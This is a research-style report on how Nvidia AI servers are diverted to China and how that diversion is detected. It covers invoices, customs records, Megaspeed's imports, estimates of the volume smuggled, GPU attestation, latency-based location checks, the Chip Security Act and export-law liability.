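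The $1 billion estimate comes from the contracts rather than the photographs. At the newspaper's prices, it would buy 2,000 to 2,400 B200 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 GPUs, though some of the contracts were for other models. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) notes that distributors were selling to companies that supplied data centres. If the newspaper had contracts for both sales, it might have counted some servers twice. It presumably also missed many contracts, which would make the true total higher.

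Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" because it provides service and support only for authorised products. This second point concerns whether smuggling makes business sense, and the buyers paying a 50% premium evidently thought it did. They presumably had another way to get repairs.

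Supermicro and Asus denied knowing how their products had reached China, according to Engadget. The Financial Times did not suggest that Supermicro, Asus or Dell knew about the sales or the advertisements. A Supermicro carton in Shenzhen would look the same whether a reseller had deceived the company, its staff had been careless or an employee had joined the scheme. An investigator needs internal messages and approval records to determine which happened. Prosecutors cited this kind of evidence when they charged Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026.

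That indictment fits the newspaper's account fairly well. The alleged shipments, worth $510 million, came just before Gate of the Era began selling Supermicro's B200 machines. The matching timing and manufacturer do not establish that these were the same servers. Supermicro could find out by comparing a handful of serial numbers from Gate of the Era's stock with those of the servers it shipped to Company-1.

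Later reviews of smuggling, including one by the research institute Epoch AI, cite the same $1 billion figure, so they add little evidence for it.

### Removed and swapped labels

Investigators who handle or film the goods avoid many of the problems with sellers' pictures. The YouTube channel Gamers Nexus did this for a film about smuggled GPUs, and met some of the smugglers in the United States, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*. Reporters who film the goods know when and where they filmed them, but still have to find out who sold them. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s in the Florida case. Agents holding a GPU can read its label and ask Nvidia which company it was supplied to.

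Smugglers may replace the labels on GPUs before shipping them. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025 into a network that had allegedly smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. If the shipping papers used the same false name, an officer comparing them with the labels would have found nothing wrong.

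Packaging is even easier to change. Company-1's servers allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes, so a photograph of that shipment would have shown no logo. A genuine carton may also hold a replica or a different server. Cartons can be reused lawfully too. Supermicro's manual asks customers to return faulty machines in the original carton, with a return number on the outside. If a photograph shows that number, the company can look up who requested the repair.

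Swapping the sticker on a chassis is quick, as the hair dryer in the Supermicro case suggests, but the motherboard and GPUs inside still have their old labels. If the manufacturer's records match the chassis number to one server and both the motherboard and GPUs to another, someone probably swapped the chassis label, since an ordinary repair would rarely replace all those parts at once.

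## What invoices, customs records and data-centre counts show

Most diverted servers are never photographed, but the companies that handle them leave records when they pay tax, clear customs and rent space. Journalists and researchers have used these records to look for servers whose labels they never saw. Each type of record covers only part of a server's journey, so connecting a sale in California with a user in China usually takes several types.

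| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax invoice | A declared sale between two companies, often with the model, quantity and price | How the goods entered China, and whether the seller delivered them |
| Customs declaration | The importer, the seller, the goods and their declared value at one border | Where the goods went next |
| Public tender | What a university or government body wanted to buy, and sometimes who won the contract | Whether the goods arrived, and when they left the United States |
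| Company filing | The registered directors and owners, and sometimes cash and loans | Who really controls the company |
| Data-centre lease | How much space and power a company rented | What it installed there |

### The Sharetronic invoices

In 2026 Bloomberg reported on Chinese tax invoices concerning Sharetronic, a Chinese technology company. The invoices record the sale of 276 Supermicro servers, model SYS-821GE-TNHR, and 32 Dell servers for about $92 million.

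A Chinese tax invoice is fairly good evidence of a sale. The buyer needs it to reclaim value-added tax, and anyone who has the invoice number, date and amount can verify it on the tax authority's website. Even a smuggled server can have a proper invoice, since selling such a server is legal in China.

The model number on the invoices, SYS-821GE-TNHR, points to servers with Nvidia H100s or H200s rather than Nvidia's newer B200s or AMD's accelerators. The last few characters matter because Servermall's *Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNMR2 16NVMe+8SFF* describes a very similar machine with eight AMD MI300X accelerators.

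It does not settle which Nvidia chip. Nvidia also made two weaker relatives of the H100 for Chinese customers, the H800 and H20. They came on the same type of eight-GPU board, so a server of this type could in principle contain them. What was lawful depends on the chip and the date of export:

| Accelerator | Licence needed to export a server containing it to China |
|---|---|
| H100 | Yes, throughout the time this server model has been on sale |
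| H800 | Not until the 2023 controls took effect |
| H20 | Not until April 2025 |
| H200 | Yes, with case-by-case review of exports from the United States since January 2026 |

The H100 row is based on the server model's age. The model uses Intel processors that went on sale in January 2023, three months after the first controls. If these servers contained H100s, they could not have been stock from before the controls.

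The price offers another clue. The average is

$$\frac{\$92{,}000{,}000}{276+32} \approx \$299{,}000$$

per server. The Dell machines may have cost more or less than the Supermicro ones, but there were too few of them to matter much. If they cost $250,000 each, the Supermicro average was $304,000, and if they cost $500,000 each, it was $275,000. EarthMade paid $282,000 for an H100 server in January 2024, so these were very probably full AI servers, not empty chassis. With eight accelerators each, the 308 machines would hold 2,464.

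The price is much weaker evidence of smuggling, because it includes no obvious premium. China charges 13% value-added tax on computers. If the $92 million includes that tax, the seller received only about $264,000 a server, less than EarthMade paid. That price would fit either old H800 stock or H100s that had become cheaper after newer chips came out.

An invoice between two Chinese companies may not show who imported the servers or where they came from. A Chinese import declaration for the same machines would show both, and Supermicro's or Dell's records would identify the first buyer by serial number. Adding up the invoices may overstate the number of servers, because a machine that passes through three resellers appears on three invoices. Companies also sometimes issue false invoices to commit tax fraud, so delivery or payment records would strengthen the evidence. The invoices alone do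 not establish that Sharetronic, Supermicro or Dell broke US export law.

### Servers named in Chinese tenders

Chinese universities and government bodies publish records of many of their purchases, sometimes including the exact server and accelerator models. In a 2024 review of more than 100,000 procurement documents, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

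That April, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* reported that universities and research institutes had obtained restricted chips through 11 little-known Chinese retailers. Reuters could not determine whether the retailers had used stock from before the controls tightened. Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions. That was reasonable, because a distributor could easily have kept some servers for a few months.

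Old stock becomes a less convincing explanation each year, but it is hard to rule out. In 2026 Reuters found that Chinese universities had bought more restricted Supermicro servers over the previous year, though Capacity notes that how the sellers had obtained them was unclear. Rallies' *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Bought Super Micro Servers with Banned Nvidia A100 Chips* reports four buyers, two of them linked to the Chinese military. Two more universities had invited bids for similar systems, but the results were unclear. A university might have bought a second-hand A100 server from before the 2022 restrictions, and tenders rarely include the date of manufacture.

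Researchers also have to distinguish requests from purchases. A tender notice describes what the buyer wants, an award notice names the winner, and an acceptance record, if there is one, confirms delivery. A company can win a contract for a B200 server and then fail to find one. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply universities, companies and laboratories under US sanctions for military ties, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

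In the largest recent review, Costello (2026), writing for the business-data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. He found 374 companies involved in the purchases, and some procurement notices openly named A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, so some of those two models may have arrived lawfully before October 2023.

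Tenders are a poor guide to how many restricted chips China buys. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counted at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million and enough for seven servers, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The count is low partly because some chips were hidden inside large orders for many products and are easy to miss, but more because private internet companies, which buy most of China's AI hardware, do not have to publish tenders. The records are more useful for showing which military-linked institutions are looking for the chips.

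### Megaspeed's imports

Customs records also cover private companies. The most ambitious attempt to compare these records with the hardware in data centres concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, until 2023. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia hardware after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its block list.

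The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) used Malaysian import records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company. The records listed more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, to the subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between June 2024 and June 2025.

One record, dated 27 June 2024, describes servers with H800s, declared at $25,416,423, that were flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The published fields do not include a quantity, but at EarthMade's price that sum would buy about 90 servers, or 720 accelerators. The record also names the exporter, Aivres Systems of San Jose, and gives Speedmatrix's address near Kuala Lumpur.

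The address was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. According to WireScreen, Aivres is a subsidiary of the Chinese server company Inspur. In 2023 the United States put Inspur on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive US exports. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it was based in California.

Bloomberg published a larger count in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes its main figures. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia's staff had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is

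$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

or 37% of the imports. At the average import value of about $34,000 per GPU, the hardware would be worth $1.7 billion.

The two newspapers' totals conflict less than they appear to, because The New York Times counted one subsidiary over one year. But such totals depend heavily on which companies a researcher searches for. When the US government later put Megaspeed on the Entity List, it also listed companies called MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A search for "Megaspeed" would miss imports under those names.

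### Where the other 50,000 could be

Fifty thousand GPUs missing from a count are not necessarily in China. There are several other possibilities:

- **Storage.** Megaspeed may have kept servers in a warehouse that Nvidia did not visit.
- **Undisclosed sites.** Megaspeed or an affiliate may have rented space that neither Nvidia nor Bloomberg knew about.
- **Transit.** Some hardware may have cleared customs after Nvidia's visits, or been on its way to a data centre at the time.
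- **Resale.** Another company in Malaysia may have bought some of the servers. That could be lawful, and Nvidia's catalogue covered only servers that Megaspeed owned.
- **Double counting.** A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records.
- **Different units.** Each Blackwell GPU contains two large chips, which Nvidia has sometimes counted as two GPUs. The import total and the catalogue may not have used the same method.

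Late deliveries probably cannot explain the whole gap. Speedmatrix received shipments worth a little over $800 million between October 2025 and February 2026, or about 24,000 GPUs at $34,000 each. Even if all these GPUs had arrived by November and Nvidia had counted none of them, more than half the gap would remain.

Small errors in both totals could have a larger effect on the gap. If the import figure were 10% too high and the catalogue 10% too low, the gap would shrink from 50,000 to about 28,000. Subtracting one large estimate from another is a rough way to count missing servers. A list of serial numbers for the servers Nvidia shipped but did not find would be much better.

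Leased data-centre capacity provides a separate check on the GPU counts. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended its contract with Megaspeed in Malaysia and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At 14 kilowatts for an eight-GPU B200 server, and leaving out cooling, that capacity could run about 39,000 GPUs. The 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued would need about 150 megawatts, and all 136,000 would need 238. Older H100s use less power, but the site was too small to run 86,000 of those either.

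Megaspeed therefore needed other sites, and it may well have had them. An investigator could add up the power in all its leases to see whether the total was closer to 150 or 238 megawatts. The old count is also less useful now that the Bridge contract has ended, because Megaspeed has to move or sell whatever was in that building.

### Nvidia's denial and the company's ownership

Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no sign of smuggling. In October 2025 a spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that staff had visited Megaspeed that week, "found no evidence of diversion" and confirmed that it was running "a small commercial cloud". Nvidia said the same after an internal review in December, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

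This is good evidence that Megaspeed had a real business, unlike Flying Tiger, which had no room for its servers. It does not account for the other 50,000 GPUs, because servers found at one site are little evidence of what left another. "Small" is also an odd description of a company that had imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware, although its purchases were only a few percent of Nvidia's sales.

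In September 2024 a BIS official visited the company's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, and US officials were concerned that Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. They suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. The large shipments had begun only three months before the visit, so a new operator might well have had unopened servers.

Company filings leave it unclear who controlled Megaspeed. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company outside China owned it and that it had no Chinese shareholders. This matches the register, which lists the owner as a shell company belonging to Megaspeed's Singaporean director, James Tan. But the shell company's address was an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him, and a manager at Megaspeed said most of the directors were in China. Under the headquarters test, a Chinese head office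 would matter even if every registered shareholder were Singaporean.

The filings also did not reliably show who ran the company. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director, left the board in November 2023. The register would not have shown her role after that, but US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, more than a year and a half later, and Megaspeed says she officially left the company that August.

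The filings also don't show how Megaspeed paid for the hardware. Bloomberg found that the company had very little cash relative to its imports, according to Thairath. The Financial Times reported, according to UA.News, that the Chinese internet company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remained its largest customer. The big shipments started that month. A customer may lawfully lend money to its supplier, but if Alibaba was in effect buying the servers, BIS could argue that they needed a licence even if they never left Malaysia. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

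### The inquiries in late 2026

No government investigating Megaspeed had announced criminal charges against it by late November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement that the US Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its direct and indirect sales records in May 2025. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in June, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

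On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. Unlike Nvidia's own block list, the Entity List binds every supplier of goods covered by US export rules, including server manufacturers and resellers.

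Megaspeed says it obeys US export law. On 12 November it announced that an American law firm would take a full inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could resolve much of the uncertainty if the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, but Megaspeed has not even disclosed how many GPUs it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the day after the US listing that the inquiry was continuing. The authorities had investigated Alice Huang but released her because they had "no basis for further prosecution", according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

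The most useful evidence may be in Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that the trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether companies had re-exported AI chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, but the trade ministry said it had not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

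Export records sometimes show diversion directly. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, about the price of one H100 server. Such a search misses shipments that smugglers declare as something else.

### Estimates of the total

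Three groups have tried to estimate how many accelerators reached China illegally, including undetected ones. Some count chips, and others use H100 equivalents, a measure of computing capacity in which a B200 counts as a little over two H100s.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
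| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS, a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on sellers with one based on alleged diversions.

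The diversion estimate starts with a list of cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may not have reached China. It then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. In simplified form,

$$T = \frac{A \times r}{d}$$

where *A* is the alleged amount, *r* is the share that really reached China and *d* is the share of all smuggling that anyone detected. If *A* is 300,000 and *r* is one half, a detection rate of 25% gives a total of 600,000. A rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, and 80% gives fewer than 190,000.

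Epoch AI's central guess for the detection rate is 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Nobody knows whether smuggling AI servers is easier or harder to detect than cheating on taxes, so most of the uncertainty in the overall estimate comes from this rate.

The estimate based on sellers was about 700,000, and the one based on diversions was 530,000. Their agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods use mostly different evidence. The agreement between the three groups is less reassuring because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work.

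Two companies also account for almost 90% of the H100 equivalents in the list of alleged cases. Supermicro's Company-1 accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. If the law firm found all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs in a warehouse during its inventory, the list's total would shrink by nearly 40%. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by less, because its model already allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

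## What the server itself can report

If every GPU reported its location, nobody would need to estimate how many of Megaspeed's GPUs were missing. A GPU can already prove its identity over a network, but only if its owner connects it and allows it to respond.

Such reports would bypass the chain of resellers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Nvidia has no contract with that last customer, but it made the GPUs.

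### Serial numbers in the firmware

Some of the serial numbers that an auditor can read from a server's firmware are more reliable than others. A technician may need to rewrite the chassis number after replacing a main board, so the GPU numbers are better evidence of what the factory built.

The management controller in a server can list most of the server's parts, and it also records temperatures, power use and faults. This information goes to the owner, and the manufacturer normally receives none of it, because operators usually keep the controller on a private network. They do this because anyone who controls it can control the server.

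The manufacturer gets information mainly when the owner wants something:

| Contact | What the manufacturer may learn | When it learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or driver download | An internet address, and sometimes a customer account | The owner gets the file from someone else |
| Licence for extra features | An identifier for the server, if the licence is tied to one machine | The owner uses only the free features |
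| Request for technical help | Log files with serial numbers and firmware versions | The owner's engineers solve the problem |
| Warranty claim | The faulty part's serial number and a return address | A local firm repairs it |
| Monitoring software | A regular list of GPUs and their condition | The owner does not install it |

A server's internet address is weak evidence of its location, since a connection through another country can hide where it really is. An Nvidia GPU does not need Nvidia's permission to start, and a server in a data centre cut off from outside networks can run for years without sending its maker anything. The owner can download updates on another computer and carry them in.

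### Doing without support

Nvidia's refusal to support diverted systems is meant to make them a bad purchase. US export rules leave it little choice anyway, because they forbid companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally.

Other companies have taken over the repairs. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing restricted Nvidia accelerators, mostly A100s and H100s. One in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 a month, for roughly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. Some of those A100s may predate the controls, so the number of repairs can't be used to count diverted chips.

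How much a buyer loses without a warranty depends on how often GPUs fail. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Suppose a replacement B300 costs $100,000 in China, about a tenth of the price of a whole server there. The expected cost for an eight-GPU server is then

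$$8 \times 0.0045 \times \$100{,}000 = \$3{,}600 \text{ a year}$$

or about 1% of the server's Chinese price over three years.

That is probably too low. At 0.45% a year, the Shenzhen firm's 6,000 annual repairs would require a fleet of 1.3 million GPUs. Either GPUs in China fail more often, the firm exaggerated, or many of its repairs were for faults the American study didn't count. If the failure rate were 20 times as high, at 9%, replacements would cost $72,000 a year, which over three years adds up to 21% of the server's price. Repairing some of the GPUs instead would lower that cost, though B300s may be harder to repair than the older chips. The owner also loses up to 190,000 yuan in rent for each month a server is out of use, at the price Pan and colleagues reported.

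Losing support therefore probably reduces the value of an eight-GPU server by between a few percent and a fifth. It should matter more for a full-rack system such as the GB200 NVL72, which is liquid-cooled and in which one fault can interrupt many GPUs. But in April 2026 Chinese buyers were paying 86% more than the US price for servers with no support from Nvidia. Refusing support reduces what smugglers can charge, but their business remains profitable.

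Refusing to service diverted servers also keeps Nvidia from learning their serial numbers, because an owner in China who expects to be refused has no reason to send in log files or a faulty part.

### How a GPU proves its identity

Anyone can copy a serial number. Device attestation gives better proof, because it uses a secret key stored inside the chip:

1. When the chip is made, the manufacturer gives it a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
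2. Later, a computer that wants to check the GPU sends it a new random number.
3. The GPU calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware, then signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key.
4. The checking computer uses the certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine GPU, and compares the fingerprint with the one the manufacturer expects.

A recording of an old answer fails the check because it contains the wrong random number. A replica like those in the Supermicro case also fails, regardless of its label, because it has no key.

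Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, can run this test every day or on demand. It sends the GPU's response to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. The tool can monitor H100s and H200s, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it can't run the test on many of the GPUs in the criminal cases.

The test is only as reliable as the protection of the key and firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that H100s appear to have protection against reinstalling old firmware, which could contain known flaws. It says the current version is probably not secure enough, so reliable checks might need new chips.

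An inspector can also use a laptop to run an attestation test in a data centre with no outside connection. But a remote test does not show where the GPU is. A GPU in Shenzhen and one in Johor, in southern Malaysia, would both pass.

### What the signal delay shows

The time the answer takes can rule out some locations. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a question and gets the answer after *T* milliseconds, the signal has had to travel both ways, so the GPU's distance *d* in kilometres is at most

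$$d \leq \frac{200 \times T}{2} = 100 \times T$$

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the GPU within about 1,000 km.

The GPU could be much closer to the landmark server than 1,000 km, because cable detours, busy routers and the time the GPU needs to sign its answer all add delay. The landmark server cannot measure how much of the 10 milliseconds the signal spent travelling, so the GPU could be anywhere within a circle of that radius. The circle covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, roughly a third the size of China.

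For export controls, a circle that excludes China can be enough. The table gives approximate limits for three landmark servers. The last column allows for radio links and hollow fibres, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond.

| Landmark server | Nearest part of mainland China or Hainan | Round trip that rules it out, ordinary fibre | Round trip that rules it out, fastest links |
|---|---|---|---|
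| Singapore | 1,950 km (Hainan) | Under 19.5 ms | Under 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km (Yunnan) | Under 8.3 ms | Under 5.5 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km (Fujian) | Under 1.7 ms | Under 1.1 ms |

A GPU in Johor, near Singapore, should pass easily. The test is harder to pass in Taiwan, where a few detours in the cable could make a lawful server fail. Flying Tiger's servers could have passed only with a landmark server close to Chief Telecom's building and a very direct connection.

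The GPU's signing time can also spoil the test. If signing takes 50 milliseconds, it adds 5,000 km to the radius. The landmark server can subtract that time, but only if the chip's shortest possible signing time is known. Otherwise the server might subtract too much and pass a GPU that is in China.

Repeating the test helps because congestion varies and the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the GPU's distance. Using several landmark servers also helps, since the GPU must be where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which uses past measurements to estimate the most likely location. This may give a smaller area, but unusual routing could make the estimate wrong, whereas it would not invalidate the limit set by the speed of light.

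*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes signal delay as harder to fake than a satellite position reported by the device or a location inferred from its internet address. Avellar and Grunewald still list several ways to interfere with the delay measurement. An owner could add delay, use fast private lines to shorten it, or take control of a landmark server.

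The most serious threats to the test are a stolen key and a compromised landmark server, either of which would defeat it completely. Extra delay makes a GPU look farther away, so it can hide a location but cannot make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. A private line can remove detours but cannot carry signals faster than light, so the test's limits should be based on the speed of light rather than normal internet speeds.

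Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only once someone has installed and connected the GPU, so it misses diversion during shipping or storage, a gap that matters for resellers. It also cannot detect a sale to a neighboring company.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for monitoring GPU health that customers had to install themselves. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country GPUs were in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

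A year later, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software. It presented the software as an anti-smuggling tool that would let them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. By then the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000, by Bloomberg's count.

Nvidia's technical introduction to the tool explains the attestation but not how it establishes location. The dashboard groups machines by the site under which the customer enrolled them, which would be a weak check if the customer chose the site. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a location check, starting with Blackwell, based on communication delays to Nvidia's own servers. They describe the method as new to export enforcement. A basic prototype has worked on H100s.

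The requirement applies to cloud companies, so a front company posing as a university or an engineering firm might avoid it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to companies that ignore it.

That matters because a smuggler's easiest response is to leave the software off, so Nvidia has to notice which reports are missing. If it knows that a cloud company bought 1,000 GPUs and only 600 send reports, it can ask about the other 400. Some could be in storage or under repair, but the company should be able to produce them. For an order delivered in batches, such reports could replace a visit between deliveries. Company-1's replicas could not have sent them, although the company could still have claimed that the real servers were in boxes.

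Remote reports would also help when a customer resists a visit. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of its shipments. If the servers had been required to report from the first day, Nvidia would have had reports to check in the meantime.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

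Under the bill, as set out in an amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2025), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification within a year of the bill becoming law. Covered chips would need the mechanism before any export, re-export or in-country transfer, so the requirement would apply to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur as well as to the manufacturer. Companies with a licence or other authorisation would also have to notify the government. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill would require chipmakers to report suspicions that chips had reached prohibited users.

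The Chip Security Act would allow methods other than new hardware. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, would accept periodic site audits, certifications from US-headquartered companies that control the chips, or signals to a landmark server. Infobae described similar options in November 2026. This flexibility makes the law easier to comply with, but a company could choose paperwork, the kind of evidence that failed in Taiwan. How much the law achieved would depend on the Commerce Department's rules.

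By early November 2026, the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Eastland's sources said the text had changed little. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law. If it passes in December 2026, its requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

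### Objections to location checks

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. He says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software suggest that the required checks are feasible, though a prototype does not show that the checks would work reliably on millions of GPUs.

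Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 23 B300 servers in the United States. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest option in the bill.

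Nvidia's security objection is more serious. *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company argued that kill switches and secret backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips. A location check needs neither. Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, which runs on the customer's machines, and says the agent can only read data. *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled GPU. Customers may still worry about later requirements, with some reason, because Foster plans to propose that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they run. Such a system could disable a lawful customer's data centre by mistake or in a political dispute.

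Privacy depends on how much the software sends. Fleet Intelligence reports how heavily customers use their GPUs, how much power they draw and which parts fail. A cloud company might not want its supplier to see this data, especially if the supplier also invests in its competitors. A location check needs only a signed answer and a time, so regulators could require the location data and leave the rest optional. That would remove most of the privacy objection.

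Foreign buyers may not trust even that. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Lawful buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf could have similar doubts and choose another supplier. Publishing the code and letting an independent body run the landmark servers might reassure some buyers. Others would object to any report that reached the US government, whatever the technical design.

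In October, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. Known diversion includes only what the authorities and the press have found. Epoch AI's central estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is more than twice the total in its list of alleged cases.

Servers already sold are the hardest to cover. A firmware update might add location checks to some older GPUs, but the owner of a diverted server has no reason to install it. The update would still help, because each lawful owner who reports leaves fewer GPUs to look for. For sites without an outside connection, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick GPUs at random and have their owners send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A GPU diverted to Shenzhen would be hard to deliver to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time, though embassy staff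 would need to be able to recognise a replica.

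## Who is held responsible

Tracking can show that a server has left Malaysia, but not whether the manufacturer, the reseller or only the last owner broke the law. Under US export rules, that depends largely on what each of them knew, and the rules define knowledge broadly.

### When a seller "knows"

Legally, a seller knows that a server is going to China if it has been told so or is aware of a high probability that it is. Hughes Hubbard (2025), a law firm, pointed out that all three documents BIS issued on 13 May 2025 depend on this definition, and it expected BIS to rely on it in future cases. BIS can infer awareness from a seller's behaviour, such as disregarding facts it had or deliberately avoiding learning more. In its advice to exporters, BIS calls the latter self-blinding. A sales manager who tells customers not to mention where the servers are going therefore makes the company's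 legal position worse.

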